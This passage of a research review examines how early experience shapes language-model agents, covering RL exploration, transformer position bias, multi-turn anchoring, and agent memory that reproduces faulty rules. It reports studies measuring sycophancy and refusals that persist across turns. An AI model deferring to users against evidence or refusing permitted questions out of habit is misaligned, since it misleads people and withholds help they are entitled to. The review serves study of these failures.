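The second study, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite effect. It measured coverage, the share of options that Gemma2 models tried at least once in 50 rounds. With ten options, the untrained 2-billion-parameter model tried only 40% of them, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. Reinforcement learning lowered regret and increased the smallest model's coverage by 12%. Coverage fell over the first 10,000 updates before it rose, so an experiment that stopped at that point would have found that training reduced exploration.

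Much of the disagreement may come from what the two studies measured. An agent that tries all ten options once and then abandons the best one has perfect coverage but still counts as a suffix failure. The models also behaved differently before training. The small Gemma2 model ignored most of its options, so it had plenty of room to explore more. The untrained Qwen model picked the option with the best average in fewer than half of the first 50 rounds and had no suffix failures, so training could not improve its suffix failure rate.

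The tasks also differed. Chen and colleagues' models saw a summary of each option's average and number of uses, while Schmied and colleagues' models read the raw history and often had more options. In a 50-round game, abandoning a good option also has little time to reduce the total reward. Measuring coverage and suffix failures in the same trained models, over the same number of rounds, would show how much the findings really conflict.

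### Agents that take many steps

Agents that carry out longer tasks can also settle on one behaviour too soon. In *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They measured entropy only over the tokens that named an action, because an agent can reason in many ways and still take the same action every time.

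Agents that reasoned before acting had lower action entropy than agents that acted directly. Once a model has written that it needs to go to the kitchen, the action is nearly settled. After GRPO training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 72.8% of ALFWorld tasks with reasoning and 83.6% without it. But the same model did slightly better with reasoning when trained with PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO builds on.

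Zhang and Zhang therefore trained the agent in two stages. In the first, the agent chose an action before writing its reasoning, and they raised the sampling temperature at key points in the action. In the second, the agent went back to reasoning before it chose an action. The smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 73% with ordinary GRPO to 83%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 78% to 86%.

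Long tasks also make early steps hard to judge, because their results depend on what the agent does later. Suppose an agent can either guess at once, which works 30% of the time, or first ask a useful question. If it asks and uses the answer well, it succeeds 90% of the time, but early in training it takes pointless steps and fails in 70% of the runs where it asks. Asking then works only 27% of the time (0.3 × 0.9). GRPO gives every step in a run the same credit, so training favours guessing. By the time the agent learns to avoid the pointless steps, it may ask too rarely to discover that asking is now the better choice.

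### Entropy terms and exploration bonuses

A common remedy is to add entropy to the training objective:

objective = average reward + β × entropy

The policy that maximises this gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/β). With rewards of 0.5 and 1.0 and β = 0.1, the policy chooses the worse action 0.7% of the time, which barely lowers the average reward. With β = 0.25 it does so 12% of the time, and the average reward falls from 1.0 to 0.94. Chung and colleagues noted this drawback. A term that stops a policy from fully settling on a bad action also stops it from fully settling on the best one.

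In Zhang and Zhang's experiments, an entropy term raised ALFWorld success from 73% to 78% for the smaller model and from 78% to 82% for the larger one. On WebShop, it raised success by three points for the smaller model and one point for the larger. Using a higher temperature throughout training helped less on ALFWorld and slightly lowered success on WebShop, perhaps because it varied the reasoning more than the actions.

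Another approach is to reward unfamiliar choices. When Schmied and colleagues gave their model an extra reward of 1 during training for each option it had not yet tried, its coverage rose from about 50% to 70%. Making the agent try every option at the start improved performance even more, and the 27-billion-parameter model then came close to UCB without any training. An agent can easily try every option when there are ten buttons, but not when it can write any command it likes.

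Song and colleagues got round this problem by counting final answers instead of whole solutions. A maths problem has a vast number of possible written solutions, but the models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. The bonus for an answer that had already appeared N times was

bonus = 1/√N, up to a maximum of 1

The bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve their test results. Song and colleagues suspected that it kept sending the models back to answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus solved much of the problem. With a constant of 0.5, for example, an answer earns a bonus until its fourth appearance and a penalty after its fifth. This version beat ordinary GRPO on most test measures.

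They also tried penalising answers repeated within the same group. On unsolved questions, where the model still needed variety, the number of distinct answers in eight attempts rose from 4.8 to 5.4, while on solved questions it stayed at about 2.3. However, an agent's results are often harder to count than the answers to a maths problem, and these experiments included no multi-step tasks.

### Training across several attempts

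Ordinary training gives an agent no credit for a failed attempt that teaches it something. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) changes this by letting the agent make up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the agent writes a reflection and reads it before the next attempt. The first attempt also earns part of the later rewards:

return of attempt 1 = reward 1 + 0.6 × reward 2 + 0.6² × reward 3

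A failed first attempt followed by a success now gets a reward of 0.6 instead of zero, so exploring can lead to a reward, though success on the first attempt still gets the highest one.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B this way and compared it with the same model trained on separate attempts. The table shows the strongest of four ordinary methods, using the same number of attempts per update.

| Task | Training | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
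|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | Separate attempts | 41.6% | 44.1% |
| | Linked attempts | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | Separate attempts | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| | Linked attempts | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | Separate attempts | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| | Linked attempts | 67.8% | 89.1% |

The agents trained on separate attempts gained at most 3.1 percentage points from two more tries, as one would expect if they mostly repeated themselves. The agents trained on linked attempts gained much more, but on Minesweeper and WebShop they succeeded less often on the first try. That trade-off makes sense when a failed attempt does little harm and the agent can start again, but not when an assistant's first attempt sends a payment to a supplier.

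## How the opening of a context window affects what follows

An agent can also pick up habits from the text in its context without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt shows the totals from three invoices copied out in an unusual format, a language model will usually copy the fourth total in that format too, and will stop once the examples are gone.

Unlike an ordinary average, in-context learning often depends on the order of the evidence, partly because of how language models process text.

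### Why position matters to a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens, keep a list of numbers for each token, and update those numbers through a stack of layers. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token's numbers using a weighted average of information from tokens in the text. Causal masking limits this average to the token itself and the tokens before it. The model predicts the next token from the numbers it holds for the last token.

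Suppose a text has four tokens, and each token attends equally to every token it can. The table shows how much each token contributes to the last token's numbers.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| After three layers | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

In the second layer, the last token again draws equally on all four positions, but every position now contains some of token 1. The first token therefore gains influence with each layer, whatever its content. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives the general formula for a long text:

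influence at position x after H layers = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

Here x is the position in the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The first tenth of the text has 10% of the influence after one layer, 33% after two, 60% after three and 80% after four.

Real models don't attend equally to every token, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that a similar drift occurs with unequal attention. In a network made only of attention layers with causal masking, the first token's share would approach 100% as the number of layers grew.

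Two other parts of a transformer give more influence to recent text. One is position encoding, which gives the model information about where tokens are and usually favours nearby ones. One such method, ALiBi, lowers a token's attention score by a fixed amount m for each token of distance. By Wu and colleagues' formula, the most influential token in a network with t layers is about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.1, that is 95 tokens back in a 10-layer network and about 300 in a 32-layer one.

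The other part is the residual connection, which adds each layer's update to a token's existing numbers instead of replacing them, so the last token keeps more of its own content. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combined all three forces and predicted that influence would often be U-shaped, with the start and end of a text counting more than the middle. They tested this against the measured influence of each token in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. The average error was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections.

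Their main measurements used passages of only 256 tokens, far shorter than an agent's log. They also measured how strongly each token affected the next predicted word, but did not establish how this relates to task performance.

Many models also have an attention sink, a token that receives a great deal of attention regardless of its meaning. The sink is usually the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) links this to causal masking, under which every later token can attend to the first. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that sinks are useful because they keep a network from mixing information across tokens too much. In many models, the first token is a fixed marker for the start of the text, so heavy attention to it is not evidence that an agent relies too much on its first experience.

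### Does the first or the last item count for more?

Early studies found that the order of examples in a prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy. They did not settle whether early or late examples have more influence, because shuffling examples shows only that order matters. According to *Order Matters* (2025), Zhao and colleagues reported in 2021 that reordering the examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. A year later, Lu and colleagues found that a bad order could reduce accuracy almost to the level of guessing. *Order Matters* attributes the 2021 result to over-reliance on early examples, while Herasimchyk and colleagues cite the same study as evidence of a bias towards recent ones.

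Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested the same block of examples at different positions in the prompt. Across ten open models, putting the block at the start gave the most stable and accurate results, with gains of up to six percentage points. Smaller models were the most sensitive to position. Placing examples early can thus help a model use good ones, and would presumably also make it more likely to follow misleading ones.

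In repeated choices, the latest result can matter far more than the first. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two options 100 times. After each choice, the models saw how many points both options would have given. In one game, option A always gave 0 points, while option B gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. Right after a 10-point loss, the models rarely chose B, but one round later they mostly behaved as if the loss had never happened.

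Across four such games, the models chose the option that had paid more in the previous round 78–91% of the time, compared with 67% for humans. The models chose the option with the better average so far only 51–67% of the time. This recency bias remained even when the prompt listed every past result.

These were small 2024 models that had to answer with one letter, and they saw the results of both options, so the last round always indicated which option to choose. In Wang and colleagues' reversal task, where models saw only the result of the planet they had picked, DeepSeek-V3.2 barely reacted to recent losses. The balance between early and recent text therefore depends on the model's architecture, its training and the task. During training, a model can learn where useful information tends to be. In Wu and colleagues' small networks, retrieval was worst in the middle of the input only when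 the answers in the training data had been at the two ends.

An agent with a recency bias can still be path dependent, because it writes much of its own context and can keep copying an early choice. For example, an agent might look only at its previous choice between two tools and repeat it 95% of the time. Its tenth choice would then match its first 69% of the time, rather than 50%, even though it never looks back that far.

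### A model's own answers as evidence

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model can see its earlier answer. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was, and asked for a final answer. In some conditions the first answer stayed in the context, and in others they replaced it with "xx".

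Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible, even though seeing the answer gave it no new information about the city in question. When a second model advised a different answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. With no advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer.

Simple copying doesn't explain this. In an easier task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its own correct answer was visible. The source of the answer mattered more. When the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

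Gemma also reacted too strongly to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should therefore keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell by an average of 2.6 times the correct amount. In this example, a fall of that size would lower its confidence to 0.37, and the model would switch answers. When the first answer was visible, the two errors partly cancelled out, and final confidence was only slightly too high on average.

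GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck more closely to visible answers. An early answer can thus become harder to change just because nobody objects to it, but a clear objection can still overturn it. If the invoice assistant writes "tool B is down" in the morning, it may keep treating the tool as down all day unless someone tells it that the server is back.

Errors visible in the context can also lead to more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning, in a task where a model looks up numbers and keeps a running total over many turns. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect did not depend on model size, but it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Prompting the models to check earlier work did not eliminate it.

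### Early wrong assumptions in a conversation

A user often reveals what they want over several messages, and a model may guess the rest too soon. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, but the user doesn't mention until the last message that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before then will say three hours, when the correct answer is five.

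Fifteen models performed an average of 39% worse when an instruction was split into pieces across several messages than when they received the original in one message. Putting all the pieces in one message preserved 95% of performance, so the pieces contained nearly all the necessary information. The models' best attempts at each instruction were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. One would expect this pattern if success depended heavily on chance events during the conversation.

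Laban and colleagues found that the models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied too much on their own earlier attempts. The researchers also tried repeating the user's information. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four tasks.

| How the user gave the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
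| One at a time, repeating earlier pieces each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, then all pieces in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final message in the last row contains the same list as the single message in the first row, yet the scores are 18 and 14 points lower. This suggests that the earlier conversation still interfered after the models had all the information.

The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did about as badly as the other models, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions. Reasoning may help a model avoid repeating an arithmetic error without stopping it from guessing what a user wants.

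Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop in multi-turn performance to a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. The opening message can still shape what follows under this explanation, since a model can misread it and then build on that reading. The explanation also suggests that clarifying the user's intent may help more than making the model more capable.

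### Refusals and errors as a two-state chain

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a behaviour in one turn repeats in the next. The three behaviours studied were hallucination (any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal, and sycophancy (deferring to the user's view). Three open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters answered sets of questions in 20-turn conversations, and the researchers recorded whether each answer showed the behaviour.

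They treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. On one set of refusal questions, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and answered 67% of the time after an answer. The sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state is the trace:

trace = 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57

If the previous turn made no difference, the trace would be 1. For example, a model that refused 75% of the time, whatever happened in the previous turn, would have a trace of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The average trace over six sets of questions was 1.31. Refusal had the highest values, at 1.57 and 1.59. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers tested only on hallucination and sycophancy, had values between 0.99 and 1.40.

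Simhi and colleagues also examined hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the network, in the open models. They averaged the states at the start of answers that showed a behaviour, did the same for answers that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. It was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal but only 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination. Across models and question sets, larger angles went with larger traces (a rank correlation of 0.78). When a model switched behaviour, its hidden state typically rotated by about 77% of the full angle, as if it kept some trace of the previous turn. They call this a "geometric trap".

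### How long the influence lasts

The word "trap" suggests lock-in, but the chain itself implies something much weaker. In the refusal example, the chance of refusing is 0.90 after a refusal and 0.33 after an answer. The difference is 0.57, which is the trace minus 1, and every further turn multiplies it by 0.57 again. In general,

influence remaining after t turns = (trace − 1)ᵗ

At the average trace of 1.31, a turn's influence falls to 10% after two turns and 0.3% after five. At 1.59, it falls to 7% after five turns and 0.5% after ten. This chain also meets the conditions of the theorem that Page used, so the behaviour does not lock in, and the models in the example would eventually refuse about 77% of the time whatever happened first.

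A first-order chain considers only the latest turn, but in real conversations earlier turns may matter too. The researchers therefore compared an unbroken run of a behaviour with a run in which only the oldest turn was different. Changing the turn just before the answer had the largest effect. The effect was much smaller for turns two and three steps back but still positive, so the formula probably makes influence fade a little too fast. A behaviour would lock in only if the chance of leaving it kept shrinking quickly as the run grew longer, as in the 1/t² example for reinforcement learning. Three steps of history are too few to rule this out.

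The experiment also wasn't designed to test the effect of the opening turn. Every conversation on a given set of questions began with the same sample question and answer. For the refusal questions, the sample answer was "I refuse to answer that question." If the example had a lasting effect, it would have affected all the conversations alike and would not be visible in the trace.

### Could similar questions explain the pattern?

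Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other to make the conversations coherent. This could raise the trace even if the model had no memory. For example, a model might refuse 90% of the time in the half of conversations about dangerous topics and 30% of the time in the half about milder ones, regardless of its earlier responses. A refusal would still suggest that the topic is dangerous, which makes another refusal likely. The model would refuse 75% of the time after a refusal and answer 62.5% of the time after an answer, and these rates add up to a trace of about 1.38.

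The paper includes two further relevant tests. In one, the researchers shuffled the questions. In the other, they compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers to repeated questions after different previous states. The table shows the traces, and its last column gives the calculated sums of the two staying probabilities.

| Questions | Similar questions together | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous state |
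|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination: TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal: SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal: Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy: user is right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy: user is wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Simhi and colleagues interpret the drop after shuffling as evidence that history has more influence when a conversation stays on one topic. But shuffling also removes the similarity between neighbouring questions, which could equally have produced most of the original effect. The last column is more informative because the question stays the same. Its average trace of about 1.10 suggests a real but small influence, of which only 1% would remain after two turns. However, the column covers one model and a selected set of questions, and the earlier parts of the conversations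 still differed in other ways.

Shuffling also weakens the case for a trap inside the network. The angles between hidden states stayed about the same while the traces fell almost to 1. A model can therefore represent refusing and answering very differently and still switch freely between them. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation does not establish a cause.

### Clearing or rewriting the context

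If early text is causing errors, the most direct remedy is to remove it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, keeping only the most recent turns in the context let a model stay accurate for longer, because it saw fewer of its own errors. This works only if the task doesn't need the older information.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested ways of shortening real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full text, according to a GPT-5 judge. Keeping only the latest exchange often did as well as keeping the full history. Deleting everything before the current message made answers much worse, even though 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own.

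In one of their examples, a user first asked for code that used one method of plotting data and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from its old reply that didn't suit the new method, which caused a bug. When the old reply was left out of the context, the model wrote correct code. A summary may leave out such details, but it can also preserve a wrong conclusion. An agent halfway through a long job may also need many more of its earlier results than the model did in these ordinary conversations.

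Restating the task is less drastic. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, it recovered part of the lost performance but left the earlier mistakes in the context. Putting the restated task in a new context would avoid those mistakes, and the scores when the model received all the pieces in one message show how well that can work. However, it is hard to know which information to carry over.

A more targeted approach is to find and repair the turn where the conversation went wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once they know where it is. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest another option, presenting an agent's earlier answer as someone else's draft. They used this change to study the cause of the bias and did not test whether it improves an agent's work.

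Giving the invoice assistant a new context each morning would clear the previous day's failed call to B and everything the assistant wrote about it. It would not undo work already built on an early plan or remove "B is unreliable, use A" from the assistant's saved notes.

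## How stored notes and rules carry early mistakes forward

An old mistake in an agent's external memory can return in every new session. Nakayashiki's experiment followed a lesson from one unlucky run to a single later choice. A working agent goes round the same loop again and again:

1. It receives a task and searches its memory for records of similar tasks.
2. It copies the closest matches into its context and does the task.
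3. It saves a record of what it did and how the task turned out.
4. It may also write a lesson from several saved records and save that too.

The agent starts the next task with a memory that it has partly written itself. To find similar tasks, many systems turn each task description into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. They compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

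A memory can hold trajectories, which record the agent's actions and observations on a task, or abstractions, which are rules, summaries or skills that a model infers from trajectories. The trajectory from the invoice assistant's first morning would contain a call to tool B, a message about server maintenance and a successful call to tool A. The rule "B is unreliable, use A" is shorter and easier to apply, but it leaves out the maintenance message, the one detail that would have exposed the mistake.

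### Copying from similar past tasks

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that stored and reused trajectories. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on internet-connected devices. Each began with 100 to 180 stored trajectories and worked through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks. Most experiments used GPT-4o mini as the agent's model.

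The more closely a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. The researchers call this experience-following. If the old output was wrong, the agent tended to repeat the error and save it again, so it could retrieve the error in later tasks.

The table shows how often the agents succeeded under four rules for adding new records.

| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
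|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, although the difference on network attacks was tiny. To check whether wrong records were responsible, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same past cases but replaced its saved paths with the correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected records, and the improvement grew over time when it stored every result. Adding noise to the driving agent's initial memory also made its performance drop rapidly within 500 tasks, even though it stored nothing new.

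A simple model shows how long early errors could last. Suppose an agent stores every result. On each task it picks a stored record at random and copies it with probability f, so it succeeds if that record was a success and fails if it was a failure. Otherwise it works the task out for itself and succeeds with probability a. With n records in memory, the expected gap between the share of successes and a is

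gap = constant × 1/n^(1 − f)

If f is 0.5, the memory has to grow fourfold to halve the gap. If f is 0.9, it has to grow 1,024-fold. An agent that always copied (f = 1) would behave like Pólya's urn, in which the expected share never moves from its starting point. Storing only successes breaks this loop, because the memory then holds no failures to copy.

### Deleting records that lead to poor results

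Xiong and colleagues also let the agents delete records. Their most effective rule removed a record once the agent had retrieved it more than a set number of times and the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. When the researchers judged results against known answers, deletion raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered success on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge sometimes caused the agent to delete good records.

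In the version published in 2026, Xiong and colleagues add that even a record of apparently correct work can mislead an agent on another task. They suggest using the results of later tasks to judge the quality of stored records, which requires no extra labeling.

However, such labels would not expose the flaw in the invoice assistant's rule. The rule has a good record because tool A works on 80% of mornings. Its harm would be visible only by comparing those results with mornings when the assistant uses tool B, which the rule discourages.

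Some scoring methods even favour an old rule over a better new one. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested a version of AutoRefine, a system that regularly deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the rules that the agent has used at least three times. The score is essentially

score = (successes / uses) × ln(1 + uses)

A rule with 40 successes in 50 uses scores 3.1, while a newer rule with five successes in five uses scores 1.8. If AutoRefine had to delete one, it would delete the newer rule.

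### How a deleted rule can return

Deleting a faulty rule may not remove the error either. Wang and colleagues describe a process they call error reproduction, in which an agent acts on a rule and later infers the same rule from the record of its actions.

The invoice assistant, for example, might read "B is unreliable, use A" every morning for 50 days. It would then have 50 trajectories in which it used A, most of them successful. If a developer deleted the rule and the assistant reviewed its trajectories for lessons, it could easily write a new rule recommending A. The study includes a prompt for a model to identify what successful trajectories share, including their "tool usage patterns".

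Deleting the original rule does not change the trajectories the agent produced with that rule in its context, or any other rules it has already inferred from them. A developer could delete these too, but would need to know which rules were in the agent's context when it produced each trajectory.

Wang and colleagues divide the risk in a single review of past trajectories into three probabilities:

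probability of storing another faulty rule = q × α × η

A faulty rule can lead to another when an agent reviews its past trajectories to write new rules. The chance that one review adds a faulty rule to memory this way is qαη. Here q is the chance that the review includes a trajectory from a task on which the agent had read a faulty rule. If it does, α is the chance that the review produces another faulty rule, and η is the chance that that rule is stored. If q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.9, the overall chance is 18%. A developer could lower q by leaving out suspect trajectories, α by changing how the model writes rules, or η by checking new rules before storing them. The formula covers only one review, so it doesn't imply that errors multiply over time.

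### Discarding guidance after use

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose Anti-Persistence, a memory that stores trajectories but no rules. For each task, the agent either reads similar trajectories directly or has a model write guidance from them, which is discarded after the task. The agent chooses between reading trajectories directly and three kinds of guidance using a formula based on upper confidence bounds (UCB), so it keeps returning to options it has rarely tried.

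The researchers tested three open models on household chores in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop and text-simulated school science experiments in ScienceWorld. The agents went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the agents' memory and tested them on separate tasks. The table shows final success averaged over the nine combinations of model and environment.

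| What the agent kept | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Trajectories, with guidance discarded after use | 59.9% |
| Trajectories only | 53.5% |
| Trajectories and abstractions | 49.3% |
| Abstractions only | 49.0% |

Discarding guidance was not always best. With Gemma-4-31B on ScienceWorld, keeping both trajectories and abstractions led to 56.3% success, compared with 54.1% for Anti-Persistence.

These four designs differ in more than what they store, since only Anti-Persistence chooses between kinds of guidance. The researchers therefore also compared two versions that both wrote guidance for the current task, only one of which stored it for later.

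| Model and environment | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the guidance lowered success in every case, but this doesn't prove that errors led to more of the same errors. Old guidance could also lower success by distracting the agent or by not fitting the new task.

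To look for error reproduction more directly, the researchers flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest difference was 55 percentage points. Wang and colleagues caution that this is only an association. An agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make both a rule and its descendants look harmful. They don't report how many rules were in each group, so the precision of the analysis is unknown.

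Another of their tests suggests that a wrong rule may do little harm on any one task. GPT-5.5 wrote correct and incorrect versions of the same skills for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. Compared with having no skills, it completed about one fewer task with the incorrect skills and about five more with the correct ones.

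Checking rules before storing them had mixed results. On WebShop, the success rate of an agent that stored only abstractions rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 selected which rules to keep. But adding the selected rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Anti-Persistence would not automatically correct the invoice assistant's habit, because nearly all of the assistant's trajectories would still show A. The assistant could work out what had happened from the maintenance message on the first morning, but only if it retrieved the trajectory containing that message from among the many later ones.

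### Misleading patterns in accurate records

Trajectories can also mislead an agent even when everything in them is true. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines spurious correlations in memory, where two things tend to occur together but neither causes the other.

In one example from ALFWorld, an agent has to heat some food. The task causes the agent to retrieve old trajectories that mention a microwave, and it also makes going to the microwave the right action. The agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever retrieved text mentions one, which fails when an old trajectory mentions a microwave only in passing. This kind of mistaken association is harder to detect when the common cause is missing from the record, as with a user's unstated preference.

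Choosing what to store can also create a false pattern. Suppose an assistant checks half of its invoices at random, half of the invoices are easy, and a run succeeds if the invoice is easy or the assistant checks it. If the assistant stores only successes, all the unchecked invoices in its memory will be easy, compared with half of the checked ones. Checked invoices will seem more likely to be difficult, even though the assistant chose them at random. Storing only successes stopped failures from multiplying in the copying model, but it can also distort what an agent infers from its memory.

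The researchers built test questions around each kind of pattern and measured how often agents relied on it. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B on ALFWorld with no memory and with four existing memory systems.

| Memory system | Success on ordinary tasks | Relied on a pattern with a recorded cause | Relied on a pattern with an unrecorded cause | Relied on a pattern created by selection |
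|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system improved ordinary performance but also made the model rely much more on misleading patterns. The researchers attribute both effects to the search, which finds records by association without checking whether they contain the cause of a good result. But they chose the questions to trigger these errors, so the percentages don't show how often they occur in normal work.

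One misleading retrieval also made decisions less accurate over the following steps, though accuracy sometimes partly recovered. The researchers' remedy, CAMEL, changes the embeddings to remove what records share only because they come from the same context. It also lowers the rank of records whose apparent relevance is unstable under small changes to the embeddings. CAMEL reduced reliance on all three kinds of pattern, while ordinary performance stayed the same or improved.

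### Thirteen identical agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), 13 copies of an agent each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with blocks, a rock, a ring and several hills, but no task. The agents used Claude Opus 4.7 and began with identical files. Every hour, the researchers cleared each agent's context and reset the island. Only the agent's files, including its notes and programs, carried over.

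The agents developed differently even though they started with the same model, instructions and island. Eight recorded that they had climbed the Spire, the island's highest point. Twelve learned how to jump onto raised platforms, but Agent 12 never got onto one in 30 hours. It spent most of that time arranging blocks into pictures, such as a butterfly and a sailboat. It still didn't use the platforms when the researchers later gave it specific goals.

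The researchers then compared the 13 agents with 13 new copies that had no notes. Every agent had an hour for each of four goals. Experience usually helped. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the new ones, and eight built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the new ones. But when the goal was a single tall tower, two experienced agents built only four blocks high, lower than any new agent.

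Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had wrongly written in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. The researchers erased every mention of this belief and ran the original and edited versions five times each. The edited version built taller towers, and the difference was statistically significant.

They also erased correct notes from two other agents. Agent 2 had learned to make extra blocks by throwing the rock hard, and without that note it built an average of two towers instead of six. Agent 1 had discovered that a block flies higher when thrown during a jump. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the Spire, but it did better when the goal was to get as many objects as possible onto it. It had apparently gone back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable. A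 correct note can therefore also keep an agent from using a better method.

These experiments show that particular notes caused particular behaviour. However, the researchers edited the notes of only three selected agents, so the results don't show how common harmful beliefs are. They also don't show whether the first few hours influenced the agents more than later ones.

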